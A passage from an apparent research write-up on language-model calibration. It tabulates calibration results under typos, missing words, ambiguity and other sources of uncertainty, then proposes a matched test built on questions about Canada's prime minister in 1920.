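| New or private questions | Chance that the model's answer is right | 0.34 to 0.68 for five models on *MSQA* | | Yes, once the questions leak |
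| Future events | Chance given the evidence at the forecast date | 0.09 for one model's stated confidence, 0.04 for a probe | 0.76 for both | Not before the event, but answers can leak into backtests |
| Known odds | The calculated chance | 0.03 to 0.27 on LifeEval | | Partly: a model can memorise the odds |
| Rewording | Same as for the original | | | Yes, if the model knows the fact |
| Typos | Same as for the original, if the text is still clear | Rose from 0.43 to 0.61 for LLaDA; no clear change for a small decision model on e-SNLI | Fell from 0.67 to 0.58 for LLaDA | Yes |
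| Missing words or objects | Chance among the answers that still fit | 0.79 for one model on unanswerable questions about images | Fell from 0.67 to 0.59 for LLaDA with deleted words | Yes, if the model recognises what remains |
| Weakened model | Chance that the weakened copy is right | Fell from 0.45 to 0.26 for probes trained with dropout and used on the original | No change, at 0.59 | Possibly, if memorised answers survive the damage |
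| Several right answers | Chance that the answer is any of them | At least 0.26 for agreement on MACE with six answers | Fell from 0.82 to 0.70 for token probability on MAQA | Yes |
| Natural ambiguity | Chance that the answer fits what the asker meant | | Fell from 0.79 to 0.77 for token probability on AmbigQA | Yes, if any listed answer counts as right |

The ECE cell for natural ambiguity is empty because Nikas and colleagues' figure of 0.543 combines AmbigQA's clear and ambiguous questions. The cells for rewording are empty because the studies that reworded questions measured accuracy or stability, or tested a new way of calculating confidence. They did not measure how rewording a test changes an existing confidence score.

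### A matched test

Two targeted literature searches found no study that scored corrupted and naturally ambiguous questions with the same calibration measure, though one may exist. Such a study would need questions that differ only in where their uncertainty comes from. Lists of office-holders make this possible. For Canada in 1920, when Meighen replaced Borden in July, a tester could write four versions of one question:

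| Version | Question | Right confidence for a model that knows the history |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Who was the prime minister of Canada in March 1920? | 1 |
| Corrupted | Who was the prime minister of Canada in ____ 1920? | Share of possible months that fit the answer |
| Naturally ambiguous | Who was the prime minister of Canada in 1920? | Share of askers who expect the answer |
| Several right answers | Name one person who was prime minister of Canada in 1920. | 1 |

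The corrupted and naturally ambiguous versions have the same two possible answers. The main difference is that the corrupted version has a blank where a word is missing. If the tester deleted "March" from the clean question without leaving a blank, the result would be the naturally ambiguous version.

The tester would also need to make sure that the same confidence is right for both versions of the question. Borden is the correct answer for 6 of the 11 months left after excluding July, when the office changed hands, or 55%. The tester could ask people which answer they would expect to the natural question, and keep only questions where the share of people choosing each answer roughly matches its share of months. A confidence of about 0.55 in Borden would then be right for both versions.

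Accuracy must also match, or the hard-easy effect could produce a difference in calibration. The tester could ask the model clean questions about March and October in separate conversations, and keep the office only if the model answers both correctly. This removes most errors due to missing knowledge. To compare two models, the tester should use only the offices that both models know.

Testers should mark every version by the same rule, counting an answer as right if it matches what the asker wanted. That is the person who held the office in the original month for the corrupted version, and the person each asker expected for the natural one. If testers know how often each answer is the wanted one, they should preferably compare the model's confidence with those frequencies directly, as Michael and colleagues did with LifeEval.

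The tester should measure confidence in several ways on every version, because the MACE results show that agreement and stated confidence can err in opposite directions. If the difference in confidence between the corrupted and natural versions has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across offices, testing 400 offices would give the average difference with a standard error of 1 percentage point.

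Suppose a model averages 57% confidence on the corrupted questions and 95% on the natural ones, when 55% is right for both. Its confidence falls when the gap is visible but not when an ordinary sentence lacks the same information, so the corrupted questions alone would make its calibration look better than it is. If it instead averages 95% on both, the tester could have found the problem with the corrupted questions, without collecting natural ones. The tester would need to repeat the comparison across many models to find out whether the models also rank in the same order on both versions.
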